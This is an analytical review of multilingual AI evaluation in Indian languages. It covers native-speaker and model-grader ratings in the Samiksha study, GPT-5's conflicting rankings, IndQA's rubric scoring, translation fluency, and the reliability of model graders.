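The −1 for a quality the reviewer couldn't judge is another possible source of error. If it goes into the average, an answer with perfect scores on the other three qualities gets (3 + 3 + 3 − 1) ÷ 4, or 2.0. Bhat and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these cases. They must also have calculated their subject and overall averages differently, because the averages for all four subjects, from 2.58 to 2.65, are higher than the overall average of 2.57.

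The rubric doesn't directly measure accuracy. The team asked about accuracy in the pilot, but reviewers without expert knowledge found it hard to judge, so the team asked about trust instead. A confident falsehood can therefore score 3, while correct legal advice scores 2 if the reviewer sensibly wants to check it.

Experts did little to fill this gap. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* states that experts reviewed a representative sample and confirmed that their judgements aligned with the reviewers'. Bhat and colleagues instead describe online workshops in which 11 experts discussed a small set of selected answers, mainly in English. They report no agreement figure, and no workshop covered law.

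### GPT-5's two rankings

Surprisingly, GPT-5 (2025) came last when reviewers rated answers one at a time but second when they compared answers in pairs. The table also gives its rank according to model graders, language models that scored the same kinds of answers.

| Judged by | Method | First place | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | Single ratings | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 14th of 14 |
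| Native speakers | Pairs | Gemma-3-27B | 2nd of 14 |
| Model graders | Single ratings | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| Model graders | Pairs | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

In the single ratings, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 2.68 and GPT-5 about 2.43. If scores typically vary by half a point from answer to answer, 1,000 ratings give a margin of error of about 0.03. Models in the middle of the ranking could easily swap places, but sampling error alone doesn't explain GPT-5's last place. GPT-5 didn't reach the top five in any language, so its low average didn't come from a few difficult languages.

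The paired comparisons used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. A model's rating rises when it beats an opponent, and rises more if the opponent is strong. GPT-5 scored close to Gemma and ranked first in Kannada and Telugu. A company choosing a model for Kannada speakers would therefore rank GPT-5 first by Elo rating but outside the top five by the other method.

The scoring rule probably explains part of this. It counts faults and gives no credit for depth, so a longer answer has more chances to lose points. Suppose two answers explain how to claim crop insurance:

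| | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| What it offers | General advice in plain language | The right scheme, the documents and the deadline |
| Content | 3 | 2 (too long) |
| Language | 3 | 1 (a grammar mistake and a badly chosen word) |
| Trust | 2 | 2 |
| Local knowledge | 2 | 3 |
| **Overall** | **2.5** | **2.0** |

A farmer who saw both might well choose the detailed one. GPT-5's answers partly fit this pattern. Bhat and colleagues found them wordy and full of jargon and abbreviations, and GPT-5 had the lowest language score of any model, 0.26 points below Gemma's. But they also found the answers poorly adapted to India, and GPT-5 ranked last on trust and in the bottom five on local knowledge. Neither of those scores is a count of faults, so the scoring rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless clumsy language led reviewers to lower the other scores too.

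GPT-5's answers may also have gone to stricter reviewers. A reviewer who rarely gives a 3 lowers the score of every model they rate, but when they compare two answers, their strictness applies equally to both. The team rated some models about four times as often as others, so different people may have rated different models. Bhat and colleagues don't describe how they assigned answers to reviewers.

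People may also simply want different things in the two tasks. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected single ratings and paired choices for the same English answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Over 500 comparisons, the two methods gave these results:

| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same verdict from both methods | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% |
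| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as roughly 60% disagreement, but only about a quarter of these disagreements are reversals. Most of the others arise because two answers can easily get the same mark out of 7, even when a reader comparing them prefers one. People also disagree when using the same method. On paired choices, one person's verdict matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting some ties as half a match.

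Random disagreement of this kind would mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings, so it can't move a model from last to second, but a consistent difference in what people reward could. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the answers one at a time marked the dense one down. That resembles GPT-5's case, although the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with dense answers doing better when rated alone.

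The study also shows that the way people judge answers can change which system looks better. One version of the model was trained on paired choices and another on single ratings. When people compared answers in pairs, the first version beat a reference model 45.1% of the time and the second 39.2%. When people rated answers one at a time, the two versions were nearly equal, with the second slightly ahead.

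The pilot suggests that such reversals aren't inevitable. Hamna and colleagues used both methods on three models, and human reviewers ranked Qwen3 first with both. For the single ratings, reviewers answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each quality instead of counting faults. The scoring rule may therefore explain the reversal in the full study, but three models are too few to tell.

The ratings Samiksha already collected could settle much of this. Among answers that reviewers judged both individually and in pairs, one could count how often GPT-5's answer won its pair despite a lower individual score. If those answers usually lost points for being too long or for language mistakes, the scoring rule would be the likely cause. Comparing GPT-5 only with other models that the same person rated would remove differences in strictness between reviewers. Bhat and colleagues report neither analysis.

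The paper describes a "GPT-5 paradox", in which model graders rate GPT-5 highly and people don't. This is true when answers are rated one at a time, but in pairwise comparisons people ranked GPT-5 second and the model graders ranked it first. The paradox therefore reflects the difference between two ways of asking people at least as much as the difference between people and model graders. The paper's conclusion mentions only the low human ranking, which makes GPT-5 sound much less popular with Indian reviewers than it was.

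### When neither answer is good

The reviewers could also rate both answers in a pair as good or both as bad. They chose "both bad" in 23.8% of comparisons and "both good" in 0.6%. The share of "both bad" reached 39.3% in Tamil, and among the four subjects it was highest in health.

Both answers were probably good far more often than the 0.6% figure suggests. Reviewers who like both answers can still pick a favourite, and the task encourages this, whereas reviewers who find both useless have less reason to pick one. The 75.7% of comparisons with a winner could therefore include many pairs of good answers.

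In 23.8% of comparisons, a native speaker thought neither model had given a good answer. This result is more informative and more worrying, and it is hard to reconcile with the average of 2.57 out of 3 that answers received when rated singly. The rubric may miss what makes an answer bad, or people may judge more harshly when they see two answers fail in the same way.

Gemma won 54.5% of its comparisons, while Aya Expanse 32B (2024) came last with 28.1%. An average model would win only about 38%, because so many comparisons had no winner. Gemma was therefore clearly preferred, but these win rates don't show how often its answers were good enough to use.

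Elo ratings can't show which languages the models handle well, either. Bhat and colleagues note with some surprise that Assamese, the language with the least digital text in the set, had the highest average Elo. But in the standard system, the winner of each comparison gains the points that the loser gives up, so the average stays the same however good or bad the answers are. Differences in average Elo between languages are more likely to come from how the team calculated the ratings than from the quality of the answers.

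### Answers for the wrong country

To find out why some answers scored poorly, the team examined 4,749 ratings from five models, focusing on answers with medium or low scores. Some answers to Bengali questions from India were about Bangladesh. One person asked why paying an electricity bill online saves money and whether it is safe. The answer named the Bangladeshi payment services bKash, Nagad and Rocket, but an Indian user would need UPI or PhonePe. Another person asked about paid leave for training and got an answer based on Bangladeshi labour law.

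A third question was about a dress bought online in the wrong size, with no option to return it. The answer mixed Indian and Bangladeshi authorities. This may be worse than an answer entirely about Bangladesh, which an Indian reader would probably recognise as foreign. With a mixture, the reader has to work out which parts apply.

These mistakes are understandable because most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, Bengali is written in the same script in both countries, and the prompt gave no location. Asking the questions again with "the user lives in West Bengal" in the prompt would show whether the models lacked knowledge of India or had guessed the wrong country. Fixing a lack of knowledge requires better training or search, while that one added line is enough to fix a wrong guess. Bhat and colleagues don't report how often these mistakes occurred or which models made them.

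The native script of a Punjabi question, usually Gurmukhi in India and Shahmukhi in Pakistan, would often indicate the user's country. A model may be most likely to guess the wrong country when the question is romanised, because Latin letters don't give that clue. Samiksha can't test this, but a developer easily could by asking about pensions or hospital schemes in all three scripts.

The average score can hide a wrong-country mistake. If the answer about the electricity bill was otherwise clear and complete, and the reviewer would have checked it before trusting it, it would score (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25, the same as the vague but harmless answer about the pension office. Anyone using this rubric should look at the local-knowledge score separately, especially since the models differed most on it, with a gap of 0.30 points between the best and the worst.

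### Generic advice and translated English

Many poor answers gave generic information rather than information about the wrong country. A Kannada speaker asked how insurance helps farmers after drought, crop loss or the death of livestock. The answer described the general benefits of insurance but left out the Indian government's schemes, who can join them and how to claim. A pharmacy worker asked in Bengali for courses on new medicines and got a list that didn't cover cost, length or part-time study.

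Reviewers often recorded localisation failures under content, so a team that looked only at the local-knowledge score would miss some of them. In Kannada, for example, reviewers marked an unusually large number of answers as irrelevant. These answers were on the right topic and mostly correct, but they didn't help with the user's situation.

The experts in the workshops noticed similar problems. One, from the north-eastern state of Nagaland, pointed out that models recommend courses in digital technology, while many young people there want to train in beauty and spa work in bigger cities. Finance experts observed that answers are written for people with access to a bank, though many low-income women borrow informally. So even answers tailored to India may suit only a fairly narrow range of the people who live there.

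Other answers had suitable content but read like translated English. When a Gujarati speaker asked about the difference between getting a job and choosing the right one, the answer read like an article and translated phrases such as "work-life balance" and "stepping stone" word for word. Another Gujarati answer, about naming a beneficiary for an insurance policy, used long sentences full of legal terms. A Tamil answer about marriage law switched between Tamil and Latin script and between casual and legal language.

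The language score doesn't reflect how serious these faults are. Translated idioms can make a whole answer feel foreign, but they might count only as bad word choice, which loses one point. An answer loses the same amount for a spelling mistake that nobody would mind.

### When to ask a question back

A Kannada speaker asked what services the primary health centre in their village offers and whether it performs surgery. The model listed what such centres generally provide, but introduced the list with "at our village Primary Health Center", as if the list described that particular centre. The best reply would have explained that services vary and asked which village the user meant.

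Asking a follow-up question is better than answering right away when the right advice depends on something only the user knows and a wrong guess could send them to the wrong place. In the Punjabi pension question, for example, a retired factory worker may need to contact the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, while someone on Punjab's old-age pension would go to the state's social security department. The assistant can ask which pension the user means in one sentence.

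A model doesn't always need to ask the user for more details. It could have answered the farmer's insurance question at once by naming the national scheme, and it could have answered the Bengali question about an electricity bill with one sentence for each country. In an emergency, asking questions can do harm by delaying care. The health experts wanted chatbots to send people with urgent symptoms to a doctor without also suggesting yoga or home remedies, because a frightened person may choose those instead.

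A reply can also offer help and ask a question at the same time. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who writes, in a mixture of romanised Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want him to go to jail. The first chatbot reply explains in English how to file a legal complaint. A better one asks in romanised Hindi whether she would like to talk to a counsellor first, and gives her the number of the women's helpline, 181, where she can speak in her own language. With the number, she can get help immediately, even if she never writes back.

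Civil-society organisations in the pilot had already asked for this behaviour. One told Hamna and colleagues that a chatbot "should ask back" before it answers, because people rarely give all the details at first. Another had found that community health workers like short answers while patients prefer longer, more reassuring ones, so it may also help to ask who the user is.

Samiksha's rubric discourages such questions. Each test has one question and one answer, so a reply that only asks which village the user means would "not fully answer" and be "missing details". Those two ticks give it the lowest content score, while a generic list might get a 2. Bhat and colleagues recommend follow-up questions for such cases and plan separate tests for them. Until those tests exist, tuning an assistant to this score could teach it to guess instead of asking.

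### Results for Punjabi

The models did fairly well in Punjabi, though the evidence is mixed. In the close reading of 4,749 ratings, Punjabi, Marathi and Hindi were the three languages in which both reviewers tended to give high marks. But across all 14 models, average scores were lower in Punjabi, Gujarati and Marathi than in Hindi (2.65) and Indian English (2.61), and they varied more from model to model.

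Both could be true if the gap between models is wide, because the best could write good Punjabi while the worst pulled the average down. The close reading covered GPT-5, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Sarvam-M, and left out weaker models such as Aya Expanse, which doesn't officially support Punjabi. The choice of model therefore probably matters more in Punjabi than in Hindi.

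Comparisons between languages are weak evidence because Punjabi reviewers may have been more generous than Malayalam ones. In Kannada, the best and worst models differed by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.73 in Assamese. Bhat and colleagues interpret the small gap as surprisingly consistent performance in Kannada, but it would also appear if Kannada reviewers gave nearly every answer the same marks.

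The one Punjabi question in the paper is in Gurmukhi, and the paper doesn't mention any in Shahmukhi or romanised Punjabi. The wording is also Indian, with the Sanskrit-derived *sanstha* ("organisation") and *sampark* ("contact") where a Pakistani writer would more likely choose *idara* and *rabta*. The results therefore seem to apply to Punjabi speakers in India who type in Gurmukhi, and can't show whether assistants perform differently between scripts.

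The human ranking also excludes three models that the team dropped before the human review because their answers were poor or unusable. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a Hindi model, gave romanised answers, so the ranking can't show this failure, which matters a great deal for users of several scripts. Of the other two, gpt-oss-120B repeated the prompt and Param-1-2.9B was inconsistent in Hindi.

Dropping them saved reviewers' time, but a model that answers in the wrong script can disappear from the human ranking, and a reader might assume that nobody had tested it. *The Invisible Gap* handled such failures more openly by scoring them zero. The reviewers' rubric also has no category for the wrong script, so a reviewer who received a romanised answer would have had to record it as a spelling mistake or as hard to understand. A romanised answer would have been correct, though, for a user who had typed in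 Latin letters.

### Model graders and the human reviewers

The 150,000 human judgements covered only a fraction of the answers, so the team also used four open models from 2025 as graders: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Sarvam-M, Kimi-K2 and Gemma-3-27B. The models rated answers one at a time with the same four-part rubric. The paper reports the total number of ratings as 1.3 million in one part and 1.6 million in another.

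The graders agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. When comparing two answers, they chose the same winner 92% of the time. When rating single answers, they gave exactly the same mark only 45% of the time, so the team counted only differences of "more than two points" as disagreements. Marks from 1 to 3 can't differ by more than two points, so the team probably meant two or more. By that generous standard, the graders disagreed 6% of the time.

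The graders agreed most often in English, where their overall scores were within half a point of each other more than 98% of the time. The lowest rate was 86.1%, between Qwen3 and Sarvam-M in Assamese. But half a point is twice the gap between the best and worst models in the human ratings, so two graders could score every answer within half a point of each other and still rank the models very differently.

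Kendall's tau between the graders and the human reviewers was 0.27. If this compares the two rankings of the 14 models, the rankings order 33 of the 91 possible pairs differently. With so few models, a tau of 0.27 could easily be due to chance. Bhat and colleagues call it weak to moderate agreement, which is slightly generous. Agreement was no better in the pilot, where Hamna and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.13 between graders' and people's scores for the same items, and about 0.40 between the two graders.

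The paper gives no such figure for agreement between two groups of people, so it is hard to know how much agreement to expect. It does report that two sets of human ratings put the same three models on top, in the same order, but agreed only moderately about the models in the middle.

The size of the disagreement varied by language:

| Language | Model graders | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | GPT-5 first | GPT-5 eighth |
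| Assamese | Aya Expanse last | Aya Expanse last, but a different model first |
| Gujarati and Kannada | Kimi-K2 high | Kimi-K2 low |

The graders could identify a very weak model in Assamese, but were much less reliable at choosing between good ones. They gave local knowledge an average of 2.72, higher than any other quality, and some models scored close to 3, although people saw the largest differences on this quality. The graders were given only the language, topic, question and answer, so they had no better way than the models under test to tell that a Bengali speaker lived in India.

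Qwen3-235B-Instruct was the grader closest to the human reviewers, agreeing with them on the top three models in 9 of the 11 languages. This may be partly luck, since the reviewers placed all four Qwen models in the top five, and a grader that favoured its own family would also rank them highly. There were some signs of such a bias, as every grader except Sarvam-M ranked itself second.

The team then tried to align two of the graders with people by showing them examples of human ratings. The examples came from the same language and subject as the answer being graded, and both reviewers had fully agreed on each one. Qwen3 improved slightly. For Sarvam-M, tau rose by 80%, and the published p-values are consistent with a rise from about 0.27 to 0.49. At that level, Sarvam-M would order 23 of the 91 pairs differently from people, down from 33 but still a quarter of the total.

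With the examples, Sarvam-M ranked GPT-5 sixth instead of first. This is closer to the human single ratings, where GPT-5 came last, but further from the human paired choices, where it came second. If the single ratings were unfair to detailed answers, Sarvam-M's grading may now be unfair in the same way. A team therefore has to decide which kind of human judgement it trusts before aligning a grader.

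The aligned grader might still do well at comparing pairs of answers, but the team tried the examples only on single ratings. A grader's behaviour may not carry over from one method to the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that all the graders it tested were inconsistent between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them, especially on harder questions.

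Bhat and colleagues conclude that model graders can't replace native speakers, and recommend using people to judge overall quality and graders to find specific kinds of error. That seems reasonable for faults such as repetition, which a grader can identify from the text alone. The recommendation is less reassuring for Punjabi, because the paper's discussion of agreement between graders and people gives no separate result for that language. A developer who wanted to use a grader on answers in Gurmukhi would first have to collect some Punjabi ratings and check the grader against them.

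## Expert-written tests, joint government testing and model graders

Samiksha's reviewers found it hard to judge whether an answer was accurate. In IndQA, a test of Indian culture and everyday life that OpenAI released in November 2025, experts instead decide in advance what a good answer must contain, and a model checks each reply against their list.

### How IndQA scores an answer

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions written by 261 experts from across India, including journalists, linguists and an award-winning Punjabi composer. The questions are in 12 languages, including Punjabi and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). They cover ten subject areas, such as food, history, religion, literature, sport, and law and ethics, but not health or personal finance, which are two of Samiksha's four subjects.

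The experts wrote each question in an Indian language or English, and added an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of criteria. Each criterion describes something the answer should include or avoid, and carries points according to its importance. Other experts then reviewed the material. A model grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for the criteria met ÷ total points available

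Suppose a Punjabi speaker writes that their brother's first child was born in November, and asks why the neighbours expect a big Lohri celebration this winter. In this invented example, the criteria might be:

| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the first Lohri after a birth or wedding is special | 8 | Yes |
| Describes the bonfire and the sweets that families share | 4 | Yes |
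| Mentions the songs about the folk hero Dulla Bhatti | 3 | No |
| Notes that many families now celebrate for daughters as well as sons | 3 | No |
| Doesn't confuse Lohri with Holi | 2 | Yes |

The reply earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%. Deciding whether a reply mentions Dulla Bhatti takes much less judgement than deciding how good the reply is overall. But a single grading mistake can change the score a lot. If the grader failed to recognise the explanation worth 8 points, the score would drop to 30%.

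The criteria also limit what the test can detect. The same reply would still get 70% in stiff, translated-sounding Punjabi or in a script the user can't read, unless an expert had written a criterion about style or script. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the grader or report how often its grades match the experts'.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI tried every IndQA question on its strongest models at the time, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some also on GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it also means a low score doesn't show how a model handles ordinary questions.

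Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, gives these scores from the launch:

| Company | Model | IndQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high thinking setting) | 34.9 |
| OpenAI | o3 (high setting) | 28.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 20.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 28.5 |

No scores for the leading models of December 2026 seem to be public, so these are of mostly historical interest.

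The filtering makes comparisons between companies' models unfair. Suppose two equally good models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions well, but not the same 500. The first model would score zero on a test made only of the questions it failed, while the second would still get some right. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models may be at a disadvantage. The 1.6-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 could easily come from the filtering. The effect on GPT-5 is harder to estimate because OpenAI used that model to filter only some of the questions.

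GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is also too small to mean much. If a model's score typically varies by 30 points from question to question, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 1.7 points.

### Comparing languages and scripts in IndQA

According to Adda247, GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and 44% in Hinglish on IndQA, and models did worst in Bengali and Telugu. OpenAI warns against concluding from this that GPT-5 is weaker in Bengali, because the experts wrote different questions for each language. OpenAI intends IndQA to track progress within a family of models. A higher score by GPT-5's successor on the same Bengali questions would be reasonable evidence of improvement.

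The Hindi and Hinglish scores can't measure a script gap either, because the questions differ and Hinglish adds English words, which made romanised health messages easier for models in the maternal-health study. OpenAI lists the languages without naming their scripts. The Punjabi questions are probably in Gurmukhi, since the experts work in India and Punjabi appears only once in the list. Each language has about 190 questions on average, so dividing them between scripts would leave few for each.

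### Marketing emails in 15 languages

Cultural knowledge and cultural fluency are different skills. A model might explain Lohri correctly but translate a joke so literally that it is no longer funny. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) tested cultural fluency by asking seven models to translate five English marketing emails for use in a particular country. Most of the team works at Appen, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers.

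Five native speakers of each of 15 languages, 75 in total, rated every translation into their language. The languages included Hindi for India and Urdu for Pakistan, but not Punjabi. The raters lived in the country each translation was meant for and imagined receiving the email as a customer. They scored a translation 0 if it had serious failures, 1 if it was imperfect but got the main idea across, 2 if it was mostly good and 3 if it was nearly perfect.

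The average for whole emails was 1.68. All seven models are more than a year old:

| Model | Average overall quality (0–3) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.97 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.72 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.60 |
| Llama 4 | 1.47 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1.09 |

The raters also scored 25 short phrases from the emails. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were practically tied on these phrases, and neither differed significantly from Mistral Medium 3.1. Aya Expanse 8B scored far lower, and its average score for whole emails in Urdu was only 0.15.

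### Which expressions failed

Puns scored lowest, averaging 1.45, followed by idioms at 1.65. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19. The study takes its name from a Valentine's Day advertisement for cheese with the subject line "Will you brie mine?", which models often translated as "be my cheese". That translation is grammatical but loses the pun and the romance. Models were most likely to leave idioms, such as "the cat's pajamas" (something excellent), in English.

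The difference between figurative phrases and the rest was large and statistically significant, but the difference between puns and idioms wasn't. The set contains only four puns and four idioms, so a few unusually hard phrases could have a large effect.

Some of the easier phrases were also barely cultural. "Birthday present" and "Happy Birthday" count as cultural concepts, and one of the four holiday references is "NYE2026", a discount code that a good translator would leave unchanged because a translated code wouldn't work. The average across the four categories, weighted by number of phrases, is about 2.0. This is higher than the 1.68 for whole emails, which is odd because the team picked the phrases for their difficulty. The category averages leave out phrases that stayed in English, which probably explains part of the difference.

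The raters often disagreed. Van Doren and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Alpha was 0.45 overall and 0.31 for puns, and ranged by language from 0.27 in Hindi and Mandarin to 0.57 in Dutch.

Hindi's low alpha may reflect ratings bunching at one end of the scale rather than greater disagreement between speakers. Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure less sensitive to such bunching, was 0.64 for Hindi, the highest of any language. For Urdu, alpha was 0.39 and AC2 only 0.14. Studies that report agreement between native speakers should therefore also publish the ratings themselves, or at least how often each score occurred.

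No language in the study appeared in two scripts, so the team couldn't separate the effect of script from the effect of language and had to drop script from its statistical analysis. The study therefore can't support the team's conclusion that the writing system doesn't independently predict quality.

### Government institutes test a grader in ten languages

Van Doren and colleagues relied on people for every score. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) instead compares people's judgements with those of a model grader. AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested whether two models responded safely to the same prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

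The results appeared in January 2026, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) had already summarised the tests in February 2025. The two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, date from 2024.

The institutes started from about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They translated these by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the results. The Cantonese machine translations needed heavy editing because they kept using Mandarin and simplified Chinese characters.

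A correct translation could still be a bad test question. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test respect for copyright. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so copying the poem would not infringe it. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each country instead of translating them literally.

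A third model, which the institutes don't name, labelled each response as acceptable or not. Human annotators then reviewed the labels, and the table shows how often they disagreed with them. The last column is an estimate of kappa that assumes the annotators and the grader each accepted 79% of responses, the average across the two models.

| Language | Labels that differed | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
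| Japanese | 18.9% | 0.42 |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 0.54 |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 0.68 |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 0.73 |
| French | 8.3% | 0.75 |
| Korean | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili | 5% or less | 0.85 or more |

The February 2025 summary had cited Telugu and Farsi as examples of languages with less training data where human review found errors. The amount of training data doesn't explain the full figures well. Japanese, which has plenty of digital text, had the most disagreements, while Swahili was among the languages with the fewest.

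Different annotators worked on each language, so the Japanese annotators may have been stricter. The prompts also differed. Prompts about overriding instructions caused the most disagreements in every non-English language that included them, but the Cantonese set contained no such prompts.

Most disagreements arose when a response opened with a warning but then gave unsuitable help. The grader often accepted such responses because of the warning, whereas people judged the whole response. The Canadian reviewers also found that the Cantonese grader did not account for the regional context and gave overconfident judgments about whether an unfamiliar poem was real.

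Some responses didn't fit either label. Models mixed languages in every language except English and French, and one Telugu response was largely incomprehensible. Gibberish contains no dangerous information, but calling it acceptable would be misleading. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases and suggest separate labels for gibberish, mixed languages and irrelevant answers. A Punjabi test would also need a label for responses in the wrong script.

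The disagreement rates also reflect some errors by the human annotators. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again.

### Can a model grade a low-resource language?

A model can grade answers in a low-resource language when the grading question is concrete and native speakers have checked the model's labels in that language. There is much weaker evidence that a model can judge whether an answer sounds natural or suits the reader, even when several graders agree.

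Many researchers skip the check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model graders in multilingual work. Twenty-three compared the grader with human judgments or an answer key in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a grader for conversations in five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no check, and three of those used graders on text in low-resource languages. One of the three, on Nepali, justified using GPT-4o by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

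The survey also describes Pariksha, a 2024 study of ten Indian languages, including Punjabi, by Watts and colleagues with Microsoft. When its model graders rated answers one at a time, they agreed less with the human raters, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Those models are out of date, but the human ratings are still useful, and a newer study builds on them.

The next table gives agreement figures from three studies published between August and October 2026: Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*; *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia; and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation. The studies use different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable across studies.

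| Language | What the grader judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Whether a response was a refusal | Kappa 0.91 |
| Tamil | Whether a response was a refusal | Kappa 0.85 |
| Telugu | Whether a response was a refusal | Kappa 0.56 |
| Bashkir | Grammar | Correlation 0.46 |
| Bashkir | Coherence | Correlation 0.33 |
| Bashkir | Correctness of the language | Correlation 0.16 |
| Low-resource group in M-GATE | Scores on a five-point scale | Correlation 0.80 |

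Recognising a refusal is a fairly easy task, and Gemma-4-31B (2026) did it very well in Hindi. But Garg and colleagues had only one native speaker per language review 320 labels, and the reviewer could see the grader's answer. An unsure reviewer may accept that answer, so the true agreement is probably somewhat lower than measured.

In Telugu, the reviewer disagreed with the grader on 68 of the 320 labels, but 46 of those came from four prompts. The grader may have gotten something in them wrong, or the reviewer may have read the instructions differently. A second Telugu speaker could have checked those four prompts in less than an hour.

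The Bashkir graders gave the models average scores between 1.89 and 2.89, while native speakers used a wider range, from 1.16 to 3.82. On language correctness, the graders placed the original GPT-2 (2019) above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B (2025), but native speakers ranked them the other way round. The published p-value implies about 100 ratings, so the true correlation on language correctness could be between about zero and 0.35.

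*M-GATE* is the best evidence on the other side. Its graders agreed with people at least as much in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and their scores there were neither too high nor too low on average. But the 0.80 figure compares the average of three graders with the average of three people. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so a single grader would agree less with a single person. The 0.80 figure also comes from only 100 items for the whole group of languages, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

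### Other ways to test a grader

Some studies test graders without asking native speakers for new judgements. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave graders the same correct answers in 25 languages, so their verdicts should have matched across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) summarises the result as an average kappa of about 0.3 for five graders, with lower consistency in low-resource languages.

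This figure may understate how well the graders performed. When every answer is correct, a good grader approves nearly all of them, which makes chance agreement very high. A grader that approved 95% of the answers in each language and made its few mistakes at random would have a kappa near zero.

*BabelJudge* (2026) tests model graders for particular weaknesses. The grader's score for susceptibility to redundant padding was 0.075 in English but 0.250 in Hindi. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict only 48% of the time when the two answers were swapped, no better than chance. Its overall reliability score was 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The paper reports that only Swahili falls below its proposed minimum of 0.65, but its four-language average of 0.614 means at least one other language must too.

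These tests are cheap and can quickly rule out a bad grader. They can't show that a grader notices unnatural Punjabi, because checking that requires a person who can recognize it.

### When graders make the same mistakes

Using several graders improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and their agreement makes the verdicts look more reliable than they are.

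Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 1,182 answers from Pariksha in eight Indian languages. Three people had independently rated each answer. The team compared these ratings with those of five model graders: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two people | Two graders | A grader and a person |
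|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Natural, acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

Model graders agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another on task quality, meaning whether an answer met requirements that a rater can verify. On natural language, the figure was only 58%, although two graders agreed with each other as much as two people did. A developer who saw only the agreement between graders would therefore have missed their weaker agreement with people.

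Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding graders can't fix this, since even an unlimited number would stay below the human level on the last two qualities. Their results are a little kinder to panels than that suggests. They report angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. For natural language, the correlations with the average of two people are:

| Rater | Correlation |
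|---|---|
| One grader | 0.25 |
| Average of five graders | 0.38 |
| Unlimited graders (projected) | 0.40 |
| One other person | 0.43 |

Five graders together therefore come fairly close to one person, but a panel of people is a more natural comparison. If additional people agreed with one another as much as the first three did, the average of five people would have a correlation of about 0.62. The panel of graders falls so far below this because the graders share mistakes.

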